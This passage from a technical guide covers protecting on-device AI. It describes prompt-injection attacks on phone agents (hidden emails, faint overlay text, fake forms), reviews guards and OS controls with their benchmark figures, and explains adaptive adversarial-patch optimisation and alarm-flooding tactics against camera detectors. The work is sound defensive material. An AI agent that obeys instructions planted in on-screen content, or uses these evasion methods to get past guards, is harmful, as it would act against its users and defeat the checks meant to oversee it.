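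But an attacker may be able to reconstruct what is missing, because the private weights of a model adapted from a public one often stay close to the originals. Abdollahi and colleagues cite research in which attackers combined the exposed weights with public models or similar data to learn about the training data. Some designs disguise the exposed weights, but *Game of Arrows* (2025) found a weakness shared by the lightweight disguises for language models. If each set of weights is treated as an arrow, the disguised arrow still points in a direction similar enough to the public one for an attacker to match them. The paper also presents a stronger disguise, which adds 46% to the running time, and the protected area spends about 41% of that time recovering the true results.

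A safer approach is to assume that the attacker has the exposed part. *TEESlice* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) leaves a public network outside the secure area and trains small private additions to run inside it. *AegisGuard* (Wang et al., 2025) also protects selected additions. Attackers' copies of the models it protected were about 39% accurate, about the same as when the whole model was protected. Compared with earlier partial methods, AegisGuard cut the delay to between a half and a third and used a quarter of the secure memory.

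These results concern theft. The designs may be less effective against adversarial inputs, because an attacker can tell from the exposed network which public model to use as a substitute. Huang and Chen's attack on Android apps depended on that information.

### AISeal, and what phones offer now

Google introduced AISeal for Android in October 2026. It is mainly meant to protect the user's data if someone takes over the phone's operating system, rather than to hide a model from the phone's owner. *Android's Next-Gen Enclave for On-Device AI* (Ang and Jiang, 2026) describes one protected virtual machine shared by databases of personal information, model inference and AI agents. Sharing saves memory, since three separate machines of the size used for ASGARD would take 1.5 GB. An assistant could look up the user's appointments and summarize them inside the virtual machine, and controls on outgoing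 data would let only the final answer reach Android.

Only part of this is in place. AISeal currently uses AppSearch, an Android search library, as its reference database. Ang and Jiang say that inference will come through "future integrations with AICore" and describe the limits on outgoing data as a design goal. AICore is already available on devices with Android 14 or later, according to Google's *About Android AICore*, but using AICore does not guarantee that the model runs inside AISeal.

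pKVM, the hypervisor beneath AISeal, is further along. Google's *Android Security* page says that it has achieved SESIP Level 5, a demanding security certification. That is good evidence for the virtual machine's isolation, but not for the security of the programs inside it. An email containing hidden instructions would still reach a model in AISeal as ordinary content.

The nearest equivalent on an iPhone is the Secure Enclave, a separate processor with its own protected memory. It handles face matching for Face ID and can use the phone's neural accelerator in a secure mode. Third-party developers can keep keys in the Secure Enclave but cannot run their own models there. Apple lets them encrypt Core ML model files, which the phone decrypts in memory. Huang and colleagues report that researchers have extracted Core ML models from iOS apps by searching for the usual file extensions.

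### Choosing what to put in protected memory

Suppose the number-plate camera has 16 MB of secure memory and the secure operating system uses 4 MB, leaving 12 MB. The plate-reading model doesn't fit, because its file is 17.1 MB, the size of MobileNet V1 in the SecDeep tests. A detector with the same two layers as EdgeShield has about 38,700 weights. At 8 bits per value, each layer's outputs take 3.2 MB and the whole detector needs about 6.6 MB, including the image, so it fits. At 32 bits it would need 26 MB and wouldn't fit.

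The driver in this camera's threat model already has a copy of the plate reader, so hiding the reader would achieve nothing. The secure memory should hold the detector instead. The detector's weights must be trained privately, because EdgeShield's own layers come from a public network. The detector needs about 1.9 billion multiplications per image, so a processor core that performs 10 billion per second could check four or five images in the 0.94 seconds that a car takes to drive past.

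The benefit is modest, however, because a driver who buys the same camera can still test patterns on the detector without being able to read it. At five checks a second, 1,000 attempts take just over three minutes. At a minimum, the secure code should return only "suspicious" or "not suspicious", since an exact score would help the driver improve the pattern.

If a door lock that opens for familiar faces could be infected with malware, protecting only the detector would be a mistake. The malware could ignore the detector's warning or change the model's output from "stranger" to "resident", without needing an adversarial image. The protected area should therefore include the detector, the model, the code that opens the door and the connection to the camera, because malware could otherwise replay an old picture of a resident through that connection. This calls for a protected virtual machine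 with hundreds of megabytes of memory, like ASGARD's. A compromised operating system can still prevent the virtual machine from running, so the door must stay locked when no answer arrives, with an ordinary key as the fallback.

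## Guarding language models and agents on smartphones

A phone agent is a language model that carries out tasks by operating apps. It takes a screenshot, chooses the next step, taps or types, and repeats until the task is done. Suppose a user asks an agent to find a hotel's address in a booking email and add it to the calendar. The email also contains a line asking the reader to forward the itinerary to a stranger, which the user would ignore. Scientific American's *Apple's new Siri can run your digital life. The catch is privacy* explains that the model receives the email in the same stream as the user's request. The model may therefore act on both.

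Prompt injection can arrive through any message, web page, advertisement or product review on the screen. The harm comes later than in image classification, where the wrong answer is itself the failure. An agent that has misread an email does no damage until it forwards a message, makes a payment or deletes a file, so a defence can still stop the action after the attack has fooled the model.

The programmer Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the dangerous combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out or act on the world. According to NowSecure's *iOS 27 Security* (2026), Apple used the same idea to explain the risk to developers. Removing any one of the three would help, but a phone assistant that handles email and bookings needs them all.

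### Text that only the agent can read

In *(A)I Sees What You Don't*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (July 2026) tested five open-source agents that run on a PC and control an Android phone through its debugging connection. They assumed a malicious app was already on the phone. In one attack, the app drew text over the screen too faintly for a person to see. Six vision-language models, which take both images and text, each read the faintest version in at least 18 of 20 tries. Each agent was vulnerable to at least six of the seven attacks, which also included fake login screens and interception of text the agent typed.

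The faint-text test used a harmless sentence, so its figures measure only whether the models could read the text, not whether they would obey it. But Zhang, Xie and colleagues also demonstrated a complete attack on one agent, which ended with the attacker running commands on the PC. These particular attacks are less relevant to an assistant built into a phone because they need a malicious app and a debugging connection, though an attacker could put an instruction in an ordinary, visible email without either.

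Zhang, Xie and colleagues also identify a weakness in asking the user to confirm risky actions. If the model decides when to ask, text on the screen can make a payment look like a routine step, and the user is never asked. They therefore recommend basing the decision on what the action does, not on the model's interpretation of the screen. They also suggest increasing the contrast of screenshots, which either exposes faint text or washes it out, but they expect this to give only partial protection.

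### Four positions for a defence

| Position | What it examines | Added cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter on incoming text | Each message or page, before the model reads it | Tens of milliseconds per text | Has no record of what the user authorized |
| Training or a soft prompt inside the model | Whatever the model reads | For a soft prompt, under 1% more memory and under 10% more computation | Nothing else checks the action if the attack fools the model |
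| Operating-system permission or confirmation | Which app or declared action the agent wants to use | Little computation, but some of the user's attention | An allowed app can still do the wrong thing |
| Guard model before each action | The request, the screen and the proposed action | About five seconds per action on a phone | Misses some attacks and blocks some harmless tasks |

A text filter is by far the fastest kind of model to run. *Reflex-Guard* (Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues, 2026) uses a small language model of 33 million parameters to convert each text into 384 numbers, which a simple classifier turns into a probability of harm. The filter caught 95.9% of harmful prompts and took 37.6 ms, compared with 255 ms for Llama Guard 2, a full guard model. The tests covered prompts in which the user asks for something harmful, but not instructions hidden in other people's content. Ahmed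 and colleagues also had to lower the alarm threshold from 0.25 to 0.03 for one type of disguised prompt, a change that is likely to flag more harmless text.

In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, Akinrele and Gowda (2026) compared several types of filter and found that none was best on every set of test data. Results also depended heavily on the detection threshold. They cite earlier work in which harmless texts set off detectors because they contained words such as "ignore" or "system". False alarms add up quickly for an agent because it reads many texts. If a task involves 50 harmless texts and the filter has an independent 1% chance of wrongly flagging each one, about 40% of such tasks will have at least one false alarm (1 − 0.99⁵⁰).

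Even a better filter would lack information about what the user asked the agent to do. The same sentence in an email, "Please send the deposit to this account", is an attack if the user asked for a summary of the email, but part of the job if the user asked the agent to pay the deposit.

### Distilling a guard into a soft prompt

The usual way to make a chatbot safer is to have a guard model read each reply and replace unsafe ones with a refusal. This takes a lot of memory and computation for a phone. In the Qualcomm study *Distilling Safe LLM Systems via Soft Prompts for On Device Settings* (Alfarra, Pinneri and colleagues, 2026), adding a guard to a Llama model with 1 billion parameters doubled memory use and raised the computation for each token from 2.1 to 4.6 billion operations. The guard also has to wait for the whole reply before judging it.

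Their alternative is a soft prompt, a set of about 100 learned vectors that the phone places in front of the user's text. Each has the same form as the vectors that represent words inside the model, but it need not correspond to any real word. Training leaves the model's weights alone and adjusts only these vectors, so that the model on its own answers as the model and guard would have answered together. It aims to reduce the total variation distance between the two:

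**D(p, q) = ½ · Σ |p(r) − q(r)|**

Here p(r) is the probability that the guarded pair gives reply r, q(r) is the probability that the model with the soft prompt gives it, and the sum is over all possible replies. If D is 0.05, the two systems' probabilities of giving an unsafe reply differ by at most 5 percentage points. The bound is useful only if D stays small on the prompts that real users send. A soft prompt that copies the guard well also copies the guard's mistakes.

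The soft prompt takes up very little space. For a model that uses 3,072 numbers per vector, 100 vectors at 16 bits need 0.6 MB, compared with about 1.5 GB for 3 billion weights at 4 bits. Alfarra and colleagues report under 1% more memory and under 10% more computation for two models, and a 20% improvement in safety on a standard set of harmful requests. The improvement was only a little over 5% on a collection of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training.

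Alfarra and colleagues measured the loss of usefulness on a phone with a Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 5 chip. The model's score for following instructions fell from 68.9% to 65.4%, and its score on school mathematics problems fell from 52.5% to 48.5%. They call the loss minimal, but the drop in mathematics amounts to about one in 13 of the problems the model could previously solve. The safety scores may also be slightly too high, because the judge was a larger model from the same family as the guard used in training.

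This is a good trade-off for a chatbot on a phone. The experiments give little reason to rely on it for an agent, because they tested harmful text, not instructions planted on a screen. An email that forwards a hotel booking contains nothing offensive or dangerous, so a guard that looks for harmful text would normally let it through, as would a soft prompt that imitates the guard.

### What Android and iOS enforce

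Operating systems can limit an agent without interpreting any text. Google's *Android Computer Control* describes a framework for assistants that operate other apps. Only assistants preloaded by the phone's manufacturer and granted a privileged permission can use it. Android itself asks the user for consent when the assistant first tries to use an app. Each session covers at most six apps, only one session can run at a time, and the apps run on a virtual display in the background. The user can take over at any point. Google's *Connect your app to the Android intelligence system* calls the interface "upcoming", so developers will need to check which phones have it.

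These limits reduce the damage a hijacked agent can do. If the user has allowed only the email and calendar apps, the agent can't open the banking app. But it can still forward the itinerary, because that requires only those two apps.

Google has added further controls to Gemini, its own assistant. Users can watch its progress and switch to manual control, according to the Android Developers Blog (2026). Google's *Android's Agentic Future* adds that a notification stays on the screen while Gemini operates an app, and that Gemini is designed to ask before it makes a purchase. That wording does not make clear whether ordinary code or the model itself recognizes a purchase, which matters because of the weakness that Zhang, Xie and colleagues found. Google is still building its Android safeguards against prompt injection.

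Other developers might try to build an agent on Android's accessibility interface, which lets screen readers and similar tools read the screen and press buttons. Google Play's *Permissions and APIs that Access Sensitive Information* (2025) prohibits apps from using this interface to start, plan and carry out actions autonomously. The clarified rule took effect on 28 January 2026. Google Play's *Use of the AccessibilityService API* exempts verified tools for people with disabilities and still allows fixed rules of the form "if X happens, do Y". The ban applies to apps in Google's store, so it would not stop agents that connect from a PC, like the five in the July study. Google's *Enhancing Android security* describes an Android 16 feature that lets apps protect their sensitive screens against misuse of the accessibility interface.

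On the iPhone, Siri acts through App Intents, which are actions that an app declares to the system, such as placing an order. According to Apple's *Guardrails for Siri + App Intents*, the two main controls are asking the user to confirm an action and requiring them to unlock the phone first. The system decides when to apply these checks by evaluating the risk at the time, and developers can also require either one. Developers can make the default unlocking rule stricter but not weaker, according to Blake Crosley's *Apple's First-Party Answer to Prompt Injection*. An app with its own agent needs its own protection, and Apple's *Secure your app* session recommends measures such as user confirmations.

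NowSecure reports Apple's view that only deterministic controls give auditable guarantees. A deterministic control is ordinary code that returns the same result every time, no matter how persuasive the text on the screen is. Such controls are much easier to build when apps declare their actions. If an app declares "send payment" with a recipient and an amount, the system can require confirmation without recognizing a button in a screenshot. Android's AppFunctions also let apps declare actions, whereas Computer Control works from screenshots and needs no changes to the app.

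The confirmation should show the recipient and amount that the app is about to use, because an attack may have corrupted the agent's summary. Even then, the user has to notice a wrong account number, and someone who sees 20 confirmations a day may start approving them without reading them.

### MobileGrail: a guard with a record of the task

Unlike a permission, a guard model can compare an action with the user's request. In *MobileGrail*, Zhang, Li and Chen (2026) built one small enough to run on a phone. Before each action, it receives the user's request, the current screenshot and its text, the proposed action, and up to three earlier screenshots with the actions taken, but not the agent's reasoning.

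Three earlier steps are often too few. Suppose the user asks the agent to send $30 to Daniel, whose number is in a WhatsApp chat. The agent finds the number at step 2 and selects a recipient at step 6, by which time the chat is no longer among the recent screenshots. MobileGrail therefore keeps a short written record, which it updates at every step. The record has three parts:

- what the user authorized, including details found along the way, such as Daniel's number and where it came from
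- instructions and actions that go beyond this, such as a line in an email telling the agent to share a file
- operations that the agent has completed, so that the guard can notice if it tries to make the same payment twice

Keeping authorized and unauthorized items apart matters because one source can contain both. In one of the paper's examples, the user asks the agent to compare an invitation in Notion, a workspace app, with the details in an email. The email gives the correct details but also tells the reader to revoke the invitation. A plain summary could mix the details with that instruction, and the guard might later treat the revocation as part of the user's request.

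MobileGrail also makes two separate decisions. It labels an action "unsafe" if the action itself would cause a violation, and it can "block" an action earlier, once the agent is clearly heading for one. If the agent selects the wrong person for Daniel's payment, the correct decisions are:

| Step | Proposed action | Safety label | Block? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Read Daniel's number in the chat | Safe | No |
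| 6 | Select a recipient with a different number | Safe | Optional |
| 7 | Enter $30 | Safe | Optional |
| 8 | Tap "Send", which opens a confirmation | Safe, but "unsafe" is also acceptable | Optional |
| 9 | Tap "Confirm" | Unsafe | Required |

Step 8 is ambiguous because the guard can't predict whether tapping "Send" will send the money or open another screen. Even a single app can be inconsistent. In Dropbox, "Delete link" requires confirmation, but "Share" takes effect at once.

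With a single label, a guard must mark early steps as unsafe to intervene early, so it learns to reject harmless tasks that begin the same way. Zhang, Li and Chen found an example in the data published with OS-Sentinel, an earlier guard, where the step marked as risky was a one-second wait after opening an app.

### How MobileGrail learned, and what it stopped

Training a guard like this requires knowing which tap caused the harm. Zhang, Li and Chen set up 32 apps, 22 of them imitations, with software behind them that records the effect of every action, such as money moving at step 9. A large cloud model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, wrote explanations and decisions for about 21,600 steps, and the small model learned to reproduce them.

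Some versions then went through reinforcement learning, in which the model tries different answers and receives a score for each. For the blocking decision, the model gained 2 points for blocking the action that caused a violation and lost 2 for allowing it. During the optional steps before that action, neither choice affected this score. At all other steps, the model gained 1 point for allowing the action and lost 1 for blocking it.

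The main test, MobileVeto, contains 210 recordings of attacks or other violations. Each has a harmless counterpart, usually one in which the user authorized the same operation. The best version of MobileGrail has 2 billion parameters and was trained with reinforcement learning. It labelled 76.2% of the violating actions unsafe and blocked them, compared with 64.5% for the same model before any training. It blocked too early in 5.2% of cases, down from 58.6%. It did about equally well on apps that were not in its training data.

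It let 20.3% of the violating actions through. Another 3.5% don't count as stopped, apparently because the model blocked them but labelled them safe. It also blocked 15.7% of the harmless tasks at least once. The harmless tasks all involve sensitive operations such as payments and file sharing, so the rate should be lower for someone who mostly makes less sensitive requests, such as asking about the weather.

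Much of the guard's ability to tell authorized actions from unauthorized ones comes from the record. In a separate experiment, Zhang, Li and Chen tested the guard on 35 pairs of nearly identical actions, with one authorized action in each pair. With the full record, the guard judged both actions correctly in 22 pairs, but without the parts about authorization, it did so in only seven.

MobileVeto follows MobileGrail's definitions, which puts guards built on other definitions at a disadvantage. OS-Sentinel stopped only 39.3% of violations and blocked 57.1% of harmless tasks. The attacks targeted agents, not the guard, but MobileGrail reads the same screen as the agent, so an adaptive attacker could add text to mislead the guard as well.

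Zhang, Li and Chen also tested the guard with a working agent on *GhostEI-Bench*, a benchmark from another team (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2026). The agent ran on Qwen3.8-27B, a much larger model than the guard. The benchmark introduces attacks such as deceptive pop-ups or messages while an agent uses apps on a simulated Android phone. A language model then reviews the agent's actions and screenshots to find out what went wrong.

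| Outcome, out of 110 tasks | No guard | With MobileGrail |
|---|---|---|
| Attack fully succeeded | 13 | 3 |
| Attack partly succeeded | 12 | 18 |
| Agent completed the task | 48 | 58 |
| Agent failed for other reasons | 37 | 31 |

Partial successes increased because the benchmark counts an attack as a partial success if the guard stops it before the final step. The guard may have increased the number of completed tasks because it gives the agent feedback on its mistakes and lets it continue, but a difference of ten tasks could also be partly chance. An unguarded agent running on a stronger model, GPT-6-Luna, completed 67 tasks, and only two attacks on it fully succeeded. If the builder has a choice of agents, choosing a better one can therefore help as much as adding a guard.

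### Which version runs on the phone

The versions that Zhang, Li and Chen timed on a phone chip differ from those that produced the 76.2% figure and the GhostEI-Bench results. The timed versions were trained without reinforcement learning and stored their weights in 4 or 8 bits, and some were trained to give a one-sentence explanation instead of a long one. In the table, "stopped" means labelled unsafe and blocked.

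| Guard | Stopped | Let through | Harmless tasks blocked | Median time | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, reinforcement learning, full precision | 76.2% | 20.3% | 15.7% | – | – |
| 2B, 4-bit, long explanation | 71.0% | 22.1% | 10.5% | 5.94 s | 3.69 GiB |
| 2B, 4-bit, short explanation | 71.4% | 19.0% | 14.3% | 4.70 s | 3.67 GiB |
| 1.6B, reinforcement learning, full precision | 58.3% | 30.0% | 16.2% | – | – |
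| 1.6B, 4-bit, short explanation | – | – | – | 5.64 s | 1.10 GiB |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, in the cloud | 95.5% | 3.4% | 7.6% | 5.11 s | – |

The fastest version took a median of 4.70 seconds per action on a Snapdragon 8 Elite. It stopped fewer violations than the best version by the paper's measure, but it also let slightly fewer through. The two versions are about equally good for a user who only wants to prevent an unwanted payment.

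Its memory use of 3.67 GiB is a bigger obstacle, because Android 17 limits a background app to 3 GiB on an 8 GB phone. Going from 8-bit to 4-bit weights reduced memory use by only about 0.1 GiB, so compressing the weights further may not solve the problem.

The 1.6-billion-parameter model needs less than a third of the larger model's memory but is slower. It takes about 3.5 seconds to process the screenshots and text and 2.1 seconds to write its answer, while the larger model takes about 2.4 seconds for each step. Its full-precision version also missed 30% of violations after reinforcement learning. It suits phones that lack the memory for the larger model, preferably alongside system confirmations for payments.

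The cloud guard is much more accurate. It let through less than a fifth as many violations as the fastest phone version and blocked about half as many harmless tasks, though it intervened too early about twice as often. But its operator receives every screen, including messages, bank balances and medical records. It also stops working if the phone loses its connection.

How much privacy a local guard protects depends on where the agent runs. The 27-billion-parameter agent in the GhostEI-Bench test would need 13.5 GB for its weights even at 4 bits, too much for nearly any phone. An agent of that size has to run on a server, which must receive the phone's screens. A guard hosted by the same provider would expose little more, while one hosted by another company would give the screens to a second recipient. The privacy argument for MobileGrail is strongest when the agent also runs on the phone,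 but then the two have to share the phone's memory.

### What the user waits for

A task with 20 actions needs 20 checks, which add about 101 seconds at the mean of 5.07 seconds each. The median of 4.70 seconds would give 94 seconds, but the mean is better for estimating a total because it includes the slow checks. The cloud guard, with a mean of 6.32 seconds, would add about 126 seconds. If a user can order a taxi by hand in 30 seconds, few people will wait for a guarded agent unless they can put the phone down in the meantime.

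These times come from a reference device, and a hot phone may be slower. If heat reduced its speed by 41.5%, as happened to the iPhone 16 Pro described earlier, the 101 seconds would become 173.

Checking only actions that pay, send or delete saves time but has several drawbacks. If a task has two such actions, the checks take about 10 seconds instead of 101.

MobileGrail updates its record as part of each check, so skipping checks leaves gaps. If it skips step 2, it never records Daniel's number and has nothing to compare with the recipient at step 9. In an experiment on a differently trained version, removing the parts of the record about authorization reduced the share of violations stopped from 82.8% to 73.1% and raised the share of harmless tasks blocked from 20.5% to 31.9%. One solution is to run the guard on every step in the background and make the agent wait only before a consequential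 action, which saves the user time but doesn't reduce battery use. The guard can keep up if the agent takes at least five seconds per step.

An agent can cause harm through actions other than payments, messages and deletions. The 32 apps in the MobileGrail study include one that can unlock a car, a VPN with servers that an attacker controls, and the phone's screen-lock settings. Making a file public is a violation even before anyone sends the link. Passwords are a particular problem because an agent can give one away by filling in a form whose button is labelled "Continue". In the GhostEI-Bench test, six attacks with fake forms succeeded against the unguarded agent and none succeeded against the guarded one. A rule that looked only for payment, sending and deletion buttons could have missed all six.

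The Dropbox example shows that a screenshot doesn't always reveal whether a tap will take effect immediately. If the agent's own model decides which actions need a check, text on the screen can also lead it to conclude that none do.

A safer design lists the actions that can skip the wait, such as scrolling, going back or opening an app that the user has allowed, and checks everything else. If eight of the 20 actions still need checking, the user waits about 41 seconds. The list should be in ordinary code, which doesn't follow instructions in on-screen text. Where an app declares its actions, the code can use those declarations instead of guessing what a button does from its label.

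Payments should require a system confirmation even if the guard allows them, since the fastest phone version misses 19% of violations. If users notice half of the wrong recipients, and their mistakes are unrelated to the guard's, about 10% would get past both. An attacker can fool both at once, for example by using an account name almost identical to the real one, so the confirmation should also show when the user has never paid that account before.

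## Testing the defence, handling alarms and updating devices

Published results can narrow the choice of defence, but they come from tests on other models, cameras and attacks, so the builder has to test the chosen defence inside the finished product. After release, someone has to respond to its alarms, watch for signs that it is failing and replace it when attackers find a way around it.

### Four tests, cheapest first

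A defence with a basic fault should go back for repair before anyone spends weeks attacking it, so the tests run in this order:

1. Run the exact file that will ship on the real device. Feed it a few hundred stored inputs and compare its answers and suspicion scores with those from development.
2. Try ordinary inputs from the place of use, to measure false alarms and lost accuracy.
3. Try known attacks, both digital and printed.
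4. Try adaptive attacks, designed with full knowledge of the defence.

After any change to the model, the defence or its threshold, the tester starts again from the beginning.

The shipped file needs its own test because results from one model may not carry over to another. Canady, Zhou and colleagues gave two object detectors the same kind of adversarial training in *Adversarially Robust Edge-Based Object Detection for Assuredly Autonomous Systems*. On attacked images, the full-size YOLOv3 gained up to 17 points of mean average precision, but YOLOv3-tiny, the version meant for edge devices, gained only 1–2. A filter's effect also depends on the model. NutNet was the best filter on average in the comparison by Zheng and colleagues, but it lowered YOLOv7's score for finding people who carried a patch from 65.1% to 63.7%.

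For a street camera, the ordinary inputs should be at least a week of continuous traffic, including rain, low sun, headlights and dirty plates. The known attacks should cover every kind of wrong answer that matters. Canady and colleagues used attacks that make a detector miss objects, report objects that aren't there or mislabel them. The equivalents for a plate reader are a missing number, a number where there is no plate, and a wrong number. The tester should keep some of these attacks secret from the developers, who might otherwise tune the threshold to the test.

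Testers should report results separately for each distance, angle and light level, because an average can hide the conditions in which a defence performs poorly. When Zheng and colleagues photographed printed patches, the defences scored 30–50% lower within 30° of head-on than at other angles. The patches also worked better at close range.

### Why a defence can pass known attacks and fail adaptive ones

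The designers of most published patches optimized them against an undefended model. Nothing in that process rewarded a patch for avoiding the detector. An adaptive attacker adds the detector to the calculation:

**minimize L(x + d) + λ · max(0, s(x + d) − τ)**

Here L is low when the model gives the wrong answer that the attacker wants, s is the detector's suspicion score and τ is the score that sets off the alarm. The second term, weighted by λ, is zero when s is below τ. If a pattern both causes the wrong answer and keeps s below τ, this search may find it, and it need not resemble any published patch.

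Some defences interfere with the search without removing the weakness. If a filter contains a step with no usable gradient, such as rounding, the tester can run the real filter forwards and use a smooth approximation of it when computing the gradient. If the defence uses random numbers, the tester can average the gradient over many random draws.

In tests by Zheng and colleagues, adaptive attacks bypassed some defences that had worked well against ready-made patches. PAD resisted these attacks because its large model is hard to optimize through, but someone could optimize a patch on a simpler copy of PAD and then try it on the original.

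People who designed a defence may give up too early when they attack it, so a separate team should do the adaptive test, with access to the model file, the code and the threshold. The test report should state how long the team tried. Kalidasu and Ganapathy showed that a driver can cheaply attack a plate reader with a printed surround, so an afternoon of searching for attacks would be far too little for a street camera.

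### Signs of a misleading result

Suppose an attack succeeds 8% of the time with 10 steps, 31% with 100 and 74% with 1,000. A tester who stopped at 10 steps and reported only the 8% figure would make the defence look stronger than it is. The table lists this and other warning signs.

| Sign | Likely explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Success keeps rising with more steps | The search stopped too early | Add steps until the success rate levels off |
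| The attack fails even when it may change the whole image | The test code has a fault, or the gradients are unusable | Repair the attack before judging the defence |
| An attack without access to the model beats one with full access | The gradients are misleading | Compute the attack on a similar model and transfer it |
| One large step beats many small ones | The gradients are misleading | Use a smooth approximation of the defence |
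| Random changes work as well as optimized ones | The optimization isn't working | Try other starting points and step sizes |
| The score leaves out inputs that the defence rejected or crashed on | The tester counted only the easy cases | Count every input, and give the false-alarm rate at the same threshold |

Costa and Pinto's 8-bit model, for example, looked robust to a direct attack but not to images computed on the 32-bit version.

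### An acceptance table for a street camera

The builder should set the limits before testing, because it is tempting to relax them afterwards. The limits below are illustrative. An attack succeeds if, as the car drives past, the camera records a wrong number or none and raises no alarm.

| Measure | Illustrative limit | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success | At most 4 of 100 passes, and no pattern more than once | 25 adaptive patterns, four passes each, by day and night |
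| False alarms | Fewer than 5 a day | At most 25 in a week of ordinary traffic |
| 95th-percentile delay | 1 second from the car's last frame to the result | Busy traffic, with the camera at its highest working temperature |
| Power | At most 2 W more than without the defence | Meter on the supply cable, averaged over a day |
| Crash of the defence | The camera keeps recording, marks its readings as unchecked and reports the fault within 10 seconds | Stop the defence 20 times, including in busy traffic |

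The first two limits allow for chance variation. If the true success rate were 10%, the chance of four or fewer successes in 100 independent passes would be 2.4%. A camera that averages five false alarms a day has just under a 5% chance of raising 25 or fewer in a week. Several alarms about the same car should count as one because they are not independent.

Each pattern has its own limit because a pattern that works every time would produce only four successes. The total would still be within its limit, even though a driver using that pattern could evade the camera whenever they liked.

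This camera can carry on after a crash because an officer can check the pictures later. The delivery robot should slow down or stop, as it would for a missing score.

### Matching the response to the harm

When a detector raises an alarm, the device can carry on and risk acting on a wrong output, or stop and risk doing so for nothing. Let q be the probability that the alarm is real and the output wrong, H the harm of acting on a wrong output and S the harm of a needless stop. Stopping is better when:

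**q · H > (1 − q) · S**

In the earlier base-rate example, only 1% of alarms were real, so stopping makes sense only if a wrong output does more than 99 times as much harm as a needless stop. When three suspicious frames in a row were required, 28% of incidents were real, which lowers the threshold to about 2.6 times. A better detector therefore justifies cautious responses in more situations.

Stopping and carrying on are not the only choices:

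| Response | Harm of a wrong output | Harm of a needless stop | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the alarm and log it | Low | Greater than that of a wrong output | A shop camera that counts visitors |
| Take another reading | Moderate | High, but a short wait does little harm | A voice-operated switch asks the user to repeat the command |
| Use a second sensor | High | High | A car checks its radar before braking on a motorway |
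| Switch to a simpler rule | High | High, and no second sensor is available | A heat cut-out protects the motor while the sound model is off |
| Stop safely | Very high | Low | A robot arm pauses if it may have missed a hand |
| Ask a person | High | Moderate, and there is time to wait | An officer checks the picture before anyone gets a fine |

Taking another reading helps with a passing reflection or a burst of noise, but a patch may still be there in the next frame. A different viewing angle may help more. If a patch is 3 metres away and facing the first camera, a second camera has to be about 1.7 metres to the side of the first to see it at 30° (3 × tan 30°).

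A simpler fallback rule is useful only if it works without the model. Where no such fallback exists, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's July 2026 guidance recommends independent hardware controls, such as emergency stops or valves that a spring returns to a safe position. It also advises operators to test override switches regularly and check that they work independently of the AI. People who receive alarms need training to recognize unreliable output and take manual control.

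### How attackers can use false alarms

An attacker who can't fool the model may be able to set off the detector instead. This is often easier, because any odd-looking input will trigger it. RobustEdge, for example, scored random noise as high as real attacks.

If the delivery robot stops for 30 seconds after every alarm, someone can keep it in one place all day by showing it a suspicious pattern each time it sets off. A sticker on a lamp post could do the same to every robot that passes. The robot could instead be limited to three such stops in ten minutes, after which it calls an operator and continues at walking pace. Alarms could then hold it still for at most 90 seconds in every ten minutes. Like the limits on computing time described earlier, this works only if the robot can still brake for a person at walking pace.

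An attacker can also use false alarms to prepare for a later attack. After a week of them, the operator may raise the threshold or switch the detector off, and the attacker then uses the real adversarial patch. To make this harder, any change to the threshold should require a second person's approval and expire on a set date. The device should also keep logging what the old threshold would have flagged.

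The fallback can also be the attacker's real target. If an identity app responds to a suspicious passport picture by letting the applicant type in the details, a fraudster will want to set off the alarm. A fallback should be at least as hard to fool as the model it replaces.

Automatic security rules carry a similar risk. The Canadian Centre suggests that small organizations start by automatically quarantining a device on simple triggers, such as new outgoing connections or sudden peaks in processor use. A defence that runs on demand, like AdROD's, can cause such a peak when someone holds up a decoy, and so trigger the quarantine. The builder should allow for the defence's normal peaks, and quarantine should cut the device's network connection without disabling its local safety functions.

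### What to record, and how to keep it offline

The operator needs enough data to tell an attack from a dirty lens, a failed update or a change of season. The Canadian Centre recommends recording the number of inferences, the model's confidence, delay, decisions and autonomous actions, along with ordinary security events. Its advice to IT security practitioners adds firmware and model hashes, attestation results and the condition of the sensors.

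| Record | What a change might mean |
|---|---|
| Model and firmware hashes | An unapproved file or an incomplete update |
| Detector version and threshold | Someone has changed the settings |
| Confidence, summarized by hour | Bad weather, a dirty lens or an attack |
| Delay and temperature | Overheating, or decoys that trigger an expensive defence |
| Number of inferences | A blocked camera, or a program flooding the model |
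| Alarms and the response to each | An attack, a change at the site or a broken detector |

An unexpected hash should trigger an immediate alert. A small fall in confidence can wait for a daily review, which keeps the number of urgent messages low. The Centre also advises organizations to write a plan for AI incidents, so staff know how to isolate, investigate and restore a device.

A device that loses its connection has to store its records and send them later. If the street camera writes 200 bytes for each of 10,000 cars a day, a month offline takes 60 MB. If it also saves a 100 KB picture of each suspicious frame, an attacker who makes every frame look suspicious would fill 1 GB in less than six minutes at 30 frames a second. The camera should therefore reserve separate space for the short records, limit the number of pictures it saves per hour and keep counting alarms after it reaches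 that limit. Number plates are personal data, so the camera should also delete pictures that nobody needs for an investigation.

The Centre recommends signing the stored logs. The device can also number each record and include a hash of the previous one, so that a missing or altered record breaks the chain. An attacker who controls the device and its key can still write false new records, but cannot change the copies the server already holds.

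### Comparing devices in a fleet

One camera's alarms are hard to interpret on their own. The Canadian Centre recommends a baseline of normal behaviour for each class of device. Suppose 1,000 similar cameras each raise an average of three false alarms a day, independently. On a typical day, about four of them will raise nine or more by chance, so investigating at nine would waste time. Across the 1,000 cameras, only about one every two weeks will reach 12 in a day by chance, so 12 is a more sensible trigger.

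Too few alarms can also indicate a problem. The chance that a working camera in this fleet raises no alarms for three days is about 1 in 8,000 (e⁻⁹). If a camera is silent for that long, its detector may have crashed or someone may have disabled it. The operator can test the detector by sending the camera a stored adversarial image.

Real sites differ more than this calculation assumes. A camera at a busy junction records more cars and should raise more alarms, so the operator should compare each camera's alarms per 1,000 cars with its own past rate and with the rates at similar sites. If the rate changes at every camera on the same day, a new software version is a likely cause. If it changes only at neighbouring cameras, the weather or a local attacker is more plausible.

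If the baseline updates itself, an attacker could raise the alarm rate a little each week until a high rate looks normal. Keeping the figures from the acceptance test as a second, fixed baseline would expose the drift.

### Sending out a new detector and reversing it

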